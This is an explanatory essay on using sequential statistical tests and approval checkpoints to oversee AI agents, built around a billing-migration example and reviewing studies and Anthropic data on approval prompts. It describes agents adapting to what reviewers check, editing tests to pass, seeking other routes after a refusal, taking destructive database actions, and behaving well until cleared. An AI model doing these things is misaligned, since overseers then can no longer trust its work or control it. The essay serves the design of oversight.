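| Information fraction | Share of the planned reviews completed | Well, but the share of accounts processed is no substitute |
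| Stopping boundary | Alarm limit | Well |
| False positive | False stop | Well |
| Missed effect | Missed harm | Well |
| Data monitoring committee | Reviewer with no stake in finishing the job | Depends on the company |

The biggest difference is that an agent's run has no control arm. Both arms of a trial go through the same flu season and the same changes in hospital practice, so the comparison cancels out their effects. If one batch of the billing migration is full of business customers with unusual contracts, any agent would make more mistakes on it, but a test against a fixed 1% error rate would count the extra mistakes against this one. The manager could create a control arm by having clerks convert a random tenth of the accounts by hand, but she wanted the agent to do that work. More likely, she will take the tolerated rate from an earlier migration and hope that the accounts are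 similar.

### What happens when nobody acts

A trial continues unless its results cross a stopping boundary and someone acts on it, whereas an approval checkpoint halts an agent's run until someone clears it. Patients keep receiving the treatment if the monitoring committee postpones its meeting, but an agent's migration waits if the manager who must approve it is on holiday.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into monitoring (watching for problems) and intervening (acting on them). If an agent keeps running by default, as a trial does, both have to work before it stops. An approval checkpoint stops the agent until a reviewer approves its work, so it protects customers even when the reviewer is slow. It protects them much less if the reviewer approves the work on thin evidence. A reviewer who checks ten accounts from a batch and approves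 it if all ten are right will approve about 60% of batches in which 5% of the accounts are wrong (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

The two defaults also put the burden of proof in different places. With a boundary for harm, the run is presumed sound until its errors indicate otherwise, but at an approval checkpoint it should in principle be presumed unsound until there is enough evidence to clear it. The second approach requires a different calculation and usually more reviews.

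### Four costs of a checkpoint

The chance of a false stop grows with each check, as the chance of a false positive does in a trial. Suppose the manager reviews ten accounts at each of the 19 checkpoints between batches and halts the run at any error. If the agent's true error rate is a tolerable 1%, each checkpoint has about a 10% chance of halting the run, and the chance of at least one false stop over the run is 85%.

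Reviewer time is easier to estimate. If a batch of 100 accounts takes half an hour to review, a review of ten takes three minutes, and all 19 reviews take just under an hour.

Waiting for a reviewer can take far longer than the reviews themselves. If the reviewer takes an average of two hours to respond, 19 three-minute reviews add 38 hours of waiting. Most trials avoid this delay because they keep treating patients while the committee meets. An agent could also avoid much of it by continuing with steps that are easy to repeat, such as copying and converting records, while it waits for an answer on steps that are hard to repeat.

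The agent may also learn what the reviewer checks. If every review compares account balances, an agent that adjusts to the reviewer's comments will produce balances that match, and a growing share of its errors will be in fields that nobody checks. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and it makes later reviews less informative, so adding a checkpoint can lower the value of the others.

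### A likelihood-ratio test for the billing run

Suppose the manager tolerates a 1% error rate and wants to stop the run if the rate is 5%. She can compare the two rates with the likelihood ratio from Wald's test. Each error multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each correct item multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. On a log scale, an error adds 1.609 and a correct item subtracts 0.041. She stops the run if the ratio reaches 20, or 2.996 on the log scale. By Ville's inequality, a run with a true error rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that limit. A closer calculation puts the chance at about 3%.

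Three errors in the first 47 reviewed items are enough to stop the run:

1. Three errors add 3 × 1.609 = 4.83.
2. The other 44 items subtract 44 × 0.0412 = 1.81.
3. The total is 3.01, just over the limit.

Two errors stop the run only if they occur within the first seven items. Each additional error extends that limit by 40 items, so four errors stop the run if they occur within the first 87 items, and five if they occur within the first 127.

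To estimate how long the alarm takes at a true rate of 5%, one can use Wald's identity. As TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* states it, the average total when the test stops equals the average number of items multiplied by the average change per item. The average change is

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.0413

and 2.996/0.0413 is about 73 reviewed items. If the manager reviews one account in ten, the agent will have processed about 730 accounts by then, of which some 37 are wrong.

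This approximation ignores overshoot, the amount by which the last error carries the total past the limit. Overshoot averages about 0.6 here, which adds roughly 15 items and brings the average to 88 items. It can also change a test's error rates. *Improving the (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that Wald's usual approximate limits do not guarantee the stated error rates when a test has both an upper and a lower limit. The billing test has only an upper limit, so its 5% bound on false stops holds.

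The choice of 5% matters more than overshoot. At any true error rate below 2.5%, the total falls on average, so a run with a 2% rate will usually finish without an alarm. If the manager would object to 2%, she has to test against a rate lower than 5%, and detection will take longer.

### Late outcomes and items that differ

The test assumes that someone can tell soon after an item is finished whether it is right. The migration's invoices arrive too late for that, so the reviewer has to judge the converted records instead. Hospitals that use AI to predict diagnoses have a similar problem. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the correct answers needed to judge such a system are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

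A substitute outcome can greatly slow detection. If the reviewer notices only 60% of the faulty records, a true rate of 5% appears to be 3%, and the average change per item falls from 0.0413 to 0.0083. By Wald's approximation, the alarm then takes about 360 reviewed items instead of 73. With one account in ten reviewed, the migration would end before the alarm sounded. Before choosing an alarm limit, the manager could plant some known errors and see how many the reviewer finds.

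The test also assumes that items are comparable. Surgeons' results raise the same difficulty, because one surgeon may treat sicker patients than another. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgical performance, describe scores that depend on each patient's expected risk of dying. If p is the expected risk and R is the increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect, then

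- a death adds log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
- a survival adds log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)], which is negative

Suppose the manager expects errors in 0.5% of simple accounts and 5% of complicated ones, and wants to detect a fivefold increase in the odds of an error. An error adds 1.59 to the running score on a simple account and 1.43 on a complicated one. A correct simple account subtracts 0.02, and a correct complicated one subtracts 0.18, nine times as much. Without this adjustment, a batch of complicated accounts would set off the alarm after about 88 reviews even if the agent made errors at the expected 5% rate.

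Errors that come in groups are less of a problem for this test than for a trial boundary. The bound on false stops holds as long as the chance of an error on the next item, given everything seen so far, is never above 1%, even if the items aren't independent. A faulty rule for one price plan breaks that condition, but the manager wants an alarm in that case.

An average can hide such a fault, as Dolin and colleagues warn about small groups of patients. If a company has 12 price plans and one small plan is entirely wrong, the overall error rate may stay under 2.5%. The manager could test each plan separately and raise the limit from 20 to 240, which keeps the chance of a false stop across all 12 tests to at most 5%. If every account on a plan is wrong, four reviews are enough to pass that limit. Checking four accounts from each plan takes 48 reviews, or about 15 minutes.

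### A fault that starts partway through

Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that Wald's test is the most efficient applies only to hypotheses that stay the same throughout. A drug usually stays the same during a trial, but an agent's error rate may change during a run, for example because later accounts are of a different kind, the company revises a discount rule, or a supplier updates the model behind the agent.

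Suppose the manager reviews every account and the first 500 have the tolerated 1% error rate. The log total falls by 0.0247 per item on average, to about −12.4. If the error rate then rises to 5%, the total has to climb 15.4 to reach the limit, which takes about 370 more items. In the betting version of the test, the bettor has only a few millionths of her dollar left and has to win back the rest before the alarm can sound.

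Reviewing one account in ten builds up less of this credit, because the first 500 accounts provide only 50 reviews. But catching the fault then takes about 103 more reviews, which are spread over 1,030 accounts, so the alarm comes at around account 1,530.

Steiner and Woodall criticise a popular surgical chart that plots the running total of expected minus observed deaths, because a surgeon with a good record can build up enough credit to hide a sudden decline. In one set of their simulations, surgeons with a normal death rate of 10% lost six patients in a row, the 94th to the 99th. At patient 100, this chart was past its limit in 32% of the simulations, while the alternative they recommend was past its limit in all of them.

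The alternative is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It uses the same scores but never lets the total go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

The formula in effect replaces the bettor with a new one who has a dollar whenever her wealth falls below a dollar. After 500 good accounts the total is at or near zero, and detecting a rise to 5% takes only about 63 reviewed items on average.

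The CUSUM keeps starting again, so it will eventually raise a false alarm if a sound run goes on long enough. It therefore gives up the bound on the chance of ever stopping a sound run and instead controls the average run length, the average number of items before a false alarm. With a limit of 20 and a true rate of 1%, that is about 1,130 items. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend the method to data that need not be independent or follow a known distribution. For the same limit, their general guarantee is an average of only at least 20 items, because it has to cover the worst case.

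A manager who runs the migration once cares more about the chance of a false stop during those 2,000 accounts. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give a bound for detectors of this kind: the chance of a false alarm within m items is at most m divided by the limit. Under this bound, guaranteeing a chance of at most 5% over 2,000 accounts requires a limit of 40,000, but a standard approximation suggests that about 570 is enough for this chart.

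The manager could also start a new likelihood-ratio test at the beginning of each batch. She would give each of the 20 bettors five cents instead of a dollar and stop when their combined wealth reaches $20. The total stake is still one dollar, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false stop to 5%. The table compares these rules when she reviews every account and the error rate rises from 1% to 5% after the first 500 accounts. The figures allow for overshoot.

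| Rule | Chance of a false stop if the rate stays at 1% | Average reviews needed to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One likelihood-ratio test, limit 20 | 3% | 390 |
| CUSUM, limit 20 | 83% | 63 |
| CUSUM, limit 570 | 5% | 145 |
| New test for each batch, combined limit 20 | At most 5% | At most 160 |

For a job of known length, the last two rules catch a late fault in less than half the time the single test takes and still keep false stops to about 5%. If a run has no planned end, limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm adds more delay. In Saha and Ramdas's main example, the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the fault begins.

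The lower CUSUM limit could still be right if an alarm only means someone spends ten minutes looking. Steiner and Woodall say an alarm on a surgical chart usually leads to an investigation, after which the chart restarts from zero.

### When the agent can learn what is checked

A tumour does not respond to the date of the next committee meeting. People do respond to inspections, and two studies have measured how.

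Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with Chile's fisheries agency, which bans the sale of hake each September while the fish reproduces. They randomly varied how often inspectors visited street markets and how predictable the visits were, and sent mystery shoppers to check whether hake was still on sale. Many sellers hid the fish, or kept it on ice and said they had bought it in August. Predictable visits were ineffective. More frequent visits backfired because sellers learned the inspectors' routine faster. Infrequent, unpredictable visits greatly reduced sales.

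American nursing homes have unannounced inspections about once a year, and 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes put less effort into care just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimated that if the same number of inspections came at unpredictable times, the threat of inspection would save 10% more lives, but regulators would have 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week. Nobody has tried this change in practice.

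Neither study shows that AI agents adapt to review in this way, but an agent could do so in several ways. Its instructions may describe the review, comments from one checkpoint may stay in its working memory for the next, and a developer may train later versions on work that reviewers approved. An agent that starts fresh for each batch and never sees the reviews has much less opportunity to adapt.

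When an agent adapts to being checked, the test's calculations are still valid, but only for the items and fields under review. If the agent takes more care over accounts it expects someone to check, a 1% error rate among reviewed accounts is weak evidence about the rest. The manager can reduce this risk by drawing the sample at random after the agent has finished a batch, and by changing which fields the reviewer examines.

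She should also not let the agent choose when to ask for a review, because it could ask when its recent results look good. An e-process stays valid even if the agent chooses the timing, as it does when the drug companies that Chugg and colleagues describe choose when to stop.

### Placing reviews before steps that can't be undone

In a trial, expected harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of patients treated, so interim analyses at equal intervals limit the harm between them about equally. But in the migration, the first three steps harm nobody, so all the harm comes from making accounts live and deleting the old records. Under the original plan, a checkpoint after every five batches would come only after 500 accounts had gone through all five steps.

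It would be safer for the agent to copy, convert and compare all 2,000 accounts before making any of them live. The manager could then review 200 accounts at random and stop if five or more are wrong. If 1% of all the accounts are wrong, this rule gives a false stop 5% of the time, and if 5% are wrong, it catches the fault 97% of the time. She doesn't need a sequential boundary, because she looks only once and no customer is affected during the review. Reviewing one account in ten during the original plan takes as much reviewer time, but the alarm comes after about 730 accounts have gone through every step.

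A rough rule for any possible checkpoint is that it is worth having if

chance of a fault × chance the review catches it × harm it would prevent > cost of the review

Suppose the run has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a fault would produce 100 wrong bills that cost $30 each to fix. The review of 200 accounts prevents 0.05 × 0.97 × $3,000 ≈ $145 of harm on average. If the review takes an hour at $50 and has about a 5% chance of causing a false stop that costs $500, it costs about $75 on average, so it is worth doing before the accounts go live. If the manager could undo a faulty go-live for $20 of computing time, the same review would prevent only about $1 of harm.

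Approval can also come in stages. The manager reverses the likelihood ratio so that it measures evidence for a 1% error rate over a 5% rate. Each correct account adds 0.041 to the ratio's natural logarithm, and each error subtracts 1.609. Without errors, the ratio reaches 20 after 73 accounts and 100 after 112. Chugg and colleagues study rewards that a regulator pays in instalments and can't take back. They show that a useless drug earns at most its entry fee on average if the instalments, each divided by the evidence level that triggers it, sum to at most that fee.

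The same reasoning works for accounts. Suppose a ratio of 20 allows the agent to make 200 accounts live, and a ratio of 100 allows the other 1,800. If the true error rate is 5%, the average number of accounts that go live is at most

200/20 + 1,800/100 = 28

A run with a 1% error rate needs about 120 reviews on average for the first release and about 190 for the second. Such a test gives evidence only about the work it samples, and Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no test before clearance can rule out a system that behaves well until it is cleared and badly afterwards. The review should therefore cover finished conversions and leave the agent as little as possible to decide after approval.

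Deletion needs its own checkpoint, after the first invoices have gone out. Waiting until then adds work, because customers keep paying bills and changing plans. The agent has to copy those changes as well before each account goes live, and someone has to check the update. The company also has to run two billing systems for a few more weeks. If storage is cheap, the company could keep a backup so that deletion is reversible, and the checkpoint would matter much less.

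Some jobs have no single point at which the harm begins. An agent that answers customers' emails can't take back any reply it sends, and the harm from a fault grows with the number of replies, as harm in a trial grows with the number of patients. Regular looks suit that job better, with a CUSUM running on a random sample of the replies. If a few replies promise refunds or close accounts, a person can still approve those before the agent sends them.

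## Experiments that apply sequential tests to AI agents

The manager had to choose both error rates for her likelihood-ratio test herself, one for a sound run and one for a faulty run. Researchers have started to estimate such quantities from records of agent runs and to test the resulting stopping rules. Most of their experiments use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, or simulations that contain no AI model. None of the experiments involved an agent doing work that customers depended on.

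### From a verifier's scores to a running likelihood ratio

Developers often pair an agent with a verifier, a second model that scores each action in the run. The score is usually between 0 and 1 and stands for the chance that the run will succeed. Stopping a run whenever its score falls below some threshold would also stop an unknown number of sound runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns the scores of any verifier into a stopping rule with a known limit on false stops.

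The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. The test statistic is a likelihood ratio that compares how probable the scores so far are in failing runs and in successful ones. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the method estimates them from a calibration set of a few hundred earlier runs whose outcomes are known:

1. Split the calibration runs at random into two parts.
2. With the first part, fit a simple statistical model for each step of a run. It predicts the probability g that the run will succeed from the scores up to that step.
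3. Convert g into a likelihood ratio by Bayes' theorem: (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of runs that succeed.
4. In the second part, take only the successful runs and record the highest ratio that each one reached at any step.
5. Set the limit high enough that only the permitted share of successful runs would ever go above it.

If an agent succeeds in 57% of its runs and the model estimates a 30% chance that the current run will succeed, the ratio is 0.7/0.3 × 0.57/0.43, or about 3.1.

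The fourth step accounts for repeated looks. A rule that checks after every action stops a run exactly when the run's highest ratio passes the limit, so the limit can be set using only each run's highest ratio. If the likelihood ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would give a limit without calibration. But they are estimates, and when Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant of Ville's limit, it stopped too many successful runs on four of their six datasets.

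The limit includes a safety margin because the calibration set is only a sample, so a strict cap on false stops requires many runs. With the settings in the experiments, a 5% cap requires at least 116 successful runs in the second part of the calibration set, and a 1% cap requires 765. With fewer runs, the method sets an infinite limit and never stops a run.

This procedure would be needed even if the scores were accurate. Suppose a verifier gives 99,000 runs a score of 0.005 and another 1,000 a score of 0.5, and both scores are exactly right. Then 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second will succeed. Stopping only the runs that score below 0.01 would still stop 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded.

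### What E-valuator caught and what it saved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions. Two of the agents used tools and had Claude Haiku 3.5 as the verifier. The third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, with a verifier trained to judge mathematical reasoning. They used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with a 40% limit on false stops.

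| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's limit | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a calibrated limit | 12% | 36% |

The method in the last row applies E-valuator's calibration procedure to the raw scores. It stays within the limit but catches less than half as many failures as E-valuator, so most of E-valuator's power comes from the likelihood ratio. E-valuator also controlled false stops on the other five datasets.

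A 40% limit is reasonable for questions that an agent can try again, but few managers would accept it for a migration. The limit applies to the share of successful runs that the rule stops, and the share of stops that are mistakes can be much higher. At the HotpotQA rates, if half of an agent's runs fail, 72% of the stopped runs would have failed. If only one run in ten fails, the figure is 22%, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong in most of the stopped runs.

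Stopping early also reduces computing costs, which developers measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the MATH dataset, the agent answered 57% of the problems correctly without stopping. With E-valuator it answered 49% correctly, which is 86% of the original accuracy, and used 84% of the tokens. This is only slightly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would have kept 84% of the accuracy for about 84% of the tokens. Stopping based on the raw scores did worse than random skipping, using more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator's best result, on one dataset, was 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens.

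The guarantee covers only false stops. On HotpotQA, 22% of failing runs continued to the end, and the method does not limit that share. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, but the method then no longer controls false stops. That version would suit an approval checkpoint.

In these experiments, a run is successful if its final answer is correct, so a run would count as successful even if the agent deleted a customer's file along the way. Sadhuka and colleagues leave the early detection of unsafe runs to future work. The method also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. A company that moves its accounts to a new billing system only once has no earlier runs of that job to calibrate on.

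### An error budget across an agent's actions

An agent that takes many risky actions, repeatedly changes itself or tries many ideas needs more than a test for one run. Three papers from 2026 divide a fixed error allowance among the actions, changes or ideas, much as an alpha-spending function divides it among interim looks. Like the adjusted Haybittle-Peto boundary, their methods rely on the total error rate being no greater than the sum of the separate error rates.

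*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) divides the 5% allowance equally among an agent's actions, such as refunds and database changes. Before each action, a program outside the agent calculates a reserve meant to cover the loss that the action could cause. If the chances that each reserve is too small add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total loss never exceeds the total reserve during the run. In a run of 50 actions, each reserve can therefore have at most a 0.1% chance of being too small.

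The program subtracts each reserve from a budget for the run. If the next reserve exceeds the remaining budget, the program replaces the action with a safer one. It may show a change without making it, record a proposed deletion, draft a large payment for a person to approve, or let a person handle a commitment to an outsider. The position of the checkpoint therefore depends on the possible loss, not on the number of steps.

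To test this, Chen recorded 360 runs in which three models worked on database tasks without limits and then calculated what the program would have allowed under different budgets.

| Budget (reserve units) | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Without any limit, the three models' losses averaged about $1,075. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, quadrupled the loss, because the reserve for deleting a database table is about 6,400. In this setting the budget mostly determines whether the agent may delete a table, which a manager could decide with a one-line rule. Budgets also transfer poorly between kinds of work. The amount needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 across Chen's four settings.

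In a replay, the recorded agent can't react to a refusal, so Chen also ran three models live against a Postgres database. At a low budget, the program prevented losses with all three, but the models differed in how many more risky actions they proposed after the first refusal. The 95% guarantee has less support than these results because it depends on each reserve being large enough as often as claimed, which Chen has not yet tested.

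### An error budget across updates

Some agents rewrite their own instructions, stored notes or tools after seeing how earlier tasks went. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which of these changes to keep. The developer freezes each update before testing it on new tasks. The update must improve at least one main objective by a margin set in advance and be non-inferior on every protected ability, as in the PACUTI antibiotic trial. The rule divides the error allowance among all the updates and measures.

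A long series of non-inferiority tests can let small losses add up. If each update may lose two points compared with the previous version, ten updates may lose 20. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version, and requires an extra test whenever the developer replaces the reference.

An update can also change how accurate the evaluator is, for example by making the agent answer in a style that an automatic grader overrates. For each update, Lonkar therefore compares the usual evaluator with a more trustworthy one, such as a panel of people, on a separate sample. With the inequality that Lonkar uses, estimating an average improvement to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 5% error rate, takes about 2,400 tasks. Estimating the evaluator's bias equally precisely takes about 9,600, because the bias can vary over a range twice as wide. These are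 worst-case numbers, but few companies could pay people to grade so many tasks for each update. Lonkar tested the method only in a statistical simulation and says that a test on a real agent is still needed.

### An error budget across candidate strategies

The more ideas an agent tries, the more likely it is that one will look good by luck. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with trading strategies. Each candidate strategy gets a share of the 5% error allowance and its own e-process, which counts only results that arrive after the candidate is registered. If a candidate gets a quarter of the allowance, its e-process must reach 1/(0.05 × 0.25) = 80. The next candidate gets a quarter of what remains, so its e-process must reach about 107. Abandoning a candidate does not free up its share, and any change to a strategy makes it a new candidate.

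One experiment simulated 3,000 research programmes in which no strategy had any real advantage. Each programme had 32 streams of random gains and losses over 768 trading days. A fixed selection rule, standing in for an AI agent, picked the streams that had recently done best and registered about ten candidates per programme.

| When a candidate is promoted | Programmes with at least one false promotion |
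|---|---|
| An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated, is significant | 93.1% |
| The candidate's own e-process reaches 20 | 18.4% |
| The e-process reaches a limit set by its share of the budget | 1.8% |

The second rule protects each candidate from repeated looks but does nothing about the number of candidates.

The shared budget slows the detection of real gains. In a second simulation, with 24 strategies and historical market data, Benhamou and colleagues added an artificial gain of 14.4% a year before costs to one strategy. Testing with the shared budget detected this gain in 70% of the simulated histories, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. It detected a gain of 9.6% a year in only 8%. On the actual prices from January 2015 to May 2026, it promoted none of the 24 strategies, while repeated ordinary testing promoted one in January 2016 that lost 0.9% a year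 over the whole period.

The billing migration has the same problem if the agent rewrites its conversion script after each failed review. The manager's review of 200 accounts passes a script with a 5% error rate about 3% of the time. If the agent submits ten such scripts in turn and the manager reviews each on a new random sample, the chance that at least one passes is about a quarter. The manager should tighten the rule with each attempt or limit the number of attempts.

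### Randomising which steps get a review

All of these rules assume that reviews help, but it is hard to tell how much from ordinary records. Reviewers focus on the steps that worry them, so reviewed steps may fail more often even if the reviews help. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid this problem by choosing at random whether to review each step. They ran their experiments on benchmarks, and the reviewer was another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, rather than a person.

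In τ-bench Retail, an agent handles simulated customers' orders by calling tools, such as those for looking up an account or cancelling an order. Each proposed tool call had a 50% chance of going to the reviewer, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The other calls ran immediately. For each type of call, comparing how often runs succeeded after reviewed and unreviewed calls estimates the effect of reviewing that type when later calls still have a 50% chance of review.

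With GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviews helped on order cancellations and item changes, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, although reviewing calls that fetched account details helped. The steps where a checkpoint is useful therefore seem to depend on the agent as well as the task.

The same data can also predict what would happen if a company reviewed every call of one type and no others. Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised runs to predict the effects of nine such policies, then tried each policy in 456 new runs. The predictions and the new runs both showed a benefit for all nine, and the new result was within the predicted interval for eight. A company could therefore compare many review policies with one randomised experiment, though the predictions depend on a statistical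 model that may not fit other tasks as well.

Results on a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, show the risk of testing many types of call. Reviewing calls to one tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). But this was one of 49 overlapping groups of calls, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial with the comparisons chosen in advance.

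Their third experiment measured when an agent is most easily led astray. A coding agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts at each problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failed attempts, it randomly received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests.

| Situation | Increase in rule violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
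|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests passing | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The difference between the first and fifth attempts could be chance, since the intervals overlap a lot. The difference between runs far from completion and runs close to it is clearer, and is a reason to review more closely near the end of a job. But the experiments used only one small model on one benchmark, and they did not measure how well a person reviews the fortieth call of the day.

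### Changes to real software

Companies usually have to judge an agent's work from noisy measurements, without the known answers that benchmarks provide. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*. They asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose up to 50 changes each to speed up NetworkX, a widely used Python package for analysing networks. Each change built on those the agent had already accepted.

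For each change, they timed the old and new versions on randomly generated networks that the agent could not see in advance, and ran two e-processes. One measured the evidence that the change achieved a required speed-up, and the other measured the evidence that it did not. Timing stopped when either reached 100, or after 150 comparisons if neither did. A clearly good or bad change therefore needed few measurements, much as a trial can stop early for benefit or futility.

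With a required speed-up of 5%, the estimated share of changes that were good enough was at least about 15% for Opus and at most 11% for Haiku. These bounds are right on average over many repetitions, so they are less certain than confidence limits. Each model made only one sequence of changes to one package, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method works on real measurements than that one model is better than the other. The changes were not tested on users.

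Cho and colleagues also give an invented example of how an agent's reactions to test results can raise an analysis's error rate. An agent makes a good change, but there is a 10% chance of a false alarm suggesting that the change is bad. If that happens, the agent responds with a "fix" that really is bad. An analysis that combines the evidence without accounting for the link between the false alarm and the bad fix gives a wrong answer 14.5% of the time, although its stated error rate is 10%. Their method keeps the rate below 10%.

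### When the agent or an attacker adapts to the test

If a developer trains an agent to get high verifier scores, its failing runs may start to score like successful ones. As long as the scores of successful runs stay the same, E-valuator still keeps false stops within its guaranteed limit, but it catches fewer failures. The number of alarms also falls, which looks like an improvement.

Chen's program is less exposed to this, because the agent never holds the passwords for the database or the payment system and can only propose actions. But the program offers no protection if someone steals those passwords. Singh proved a limit that applies to any test before clearance, so a company that keeps an agent running also has to keep checking it and be able to withdraw its permissions.

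As a simple safeguard, a person can check a random sample of the runs that the test allowed to finish. If she checks 50 and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the runs it allowed to finish failed. She has to judge the work itself, not the verifier's scores.

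## Records of approvals, thresholds and pauses in deployed AI

Companies that sell AI agents have records of users reviewing real work, though they often publish figures to support a decision they have already made. The fullest figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so each prompt works as a small checkpoint.

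### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

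Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous one will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than a reviewer who catches none. The difference in approval rates between prompts and plans is more suggestive, though people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a routine command gives them little to disagree with.

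Testing how carefully people review requires planting known errors, as the billing manager could do with her reviewer. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so adding prompts probably makes the later ones less useful. If the manager's review of 200 accounts caught a fault 13.6% of the time instead of 97%, it would prevent about $20 of harm on average and cost about $75.

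The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they had no code of their own to lose. Independent evidence points the same way, although it is thin. Before an experiment on permission prompts, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked its 16 participants about their habits. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that users' reviews contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had permission to act without asking. In 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example because it named a script but did not show what it would do. All 290 are reports of problems, so they can't show how often unreviewed work goes well.

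Refusing a command may also fail to stop what the user objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents usually look for another route after a refusal. That helps if the user objected only to the command, but not if they objected to the goal.

### Replacing prompts with something better

People who use Claude Code a lot tend to approve less and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections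 (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most interruptions therefore look like ordinary steering, and their number is a poor measure of how much harm they prevented. People who stay for 750 sessions also differ from those who try the product and leave, which may explain part of the trend.

The same publication estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the share is similar in coding, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would have a person review about one action in 125. However, Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

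*Options, Not Clicks* tested a different way to reduce permission prompts. Its system, ConLeash, let people grant lasting permission within a limit, such as one kind of resource, instead of for a whole tool. Participants chose a lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it had such a limit, and 42% of the agent's tool calls then needed no new prompt.

Anthropic's solution was auto mode, in which a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. In August 2026 the company made it the default for individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that the testers faced, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so the two together would have caught 943. A person who sees only a few doubtful commands might do better than one who has already approved 50 routine ones, but the experiment did not test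 that.

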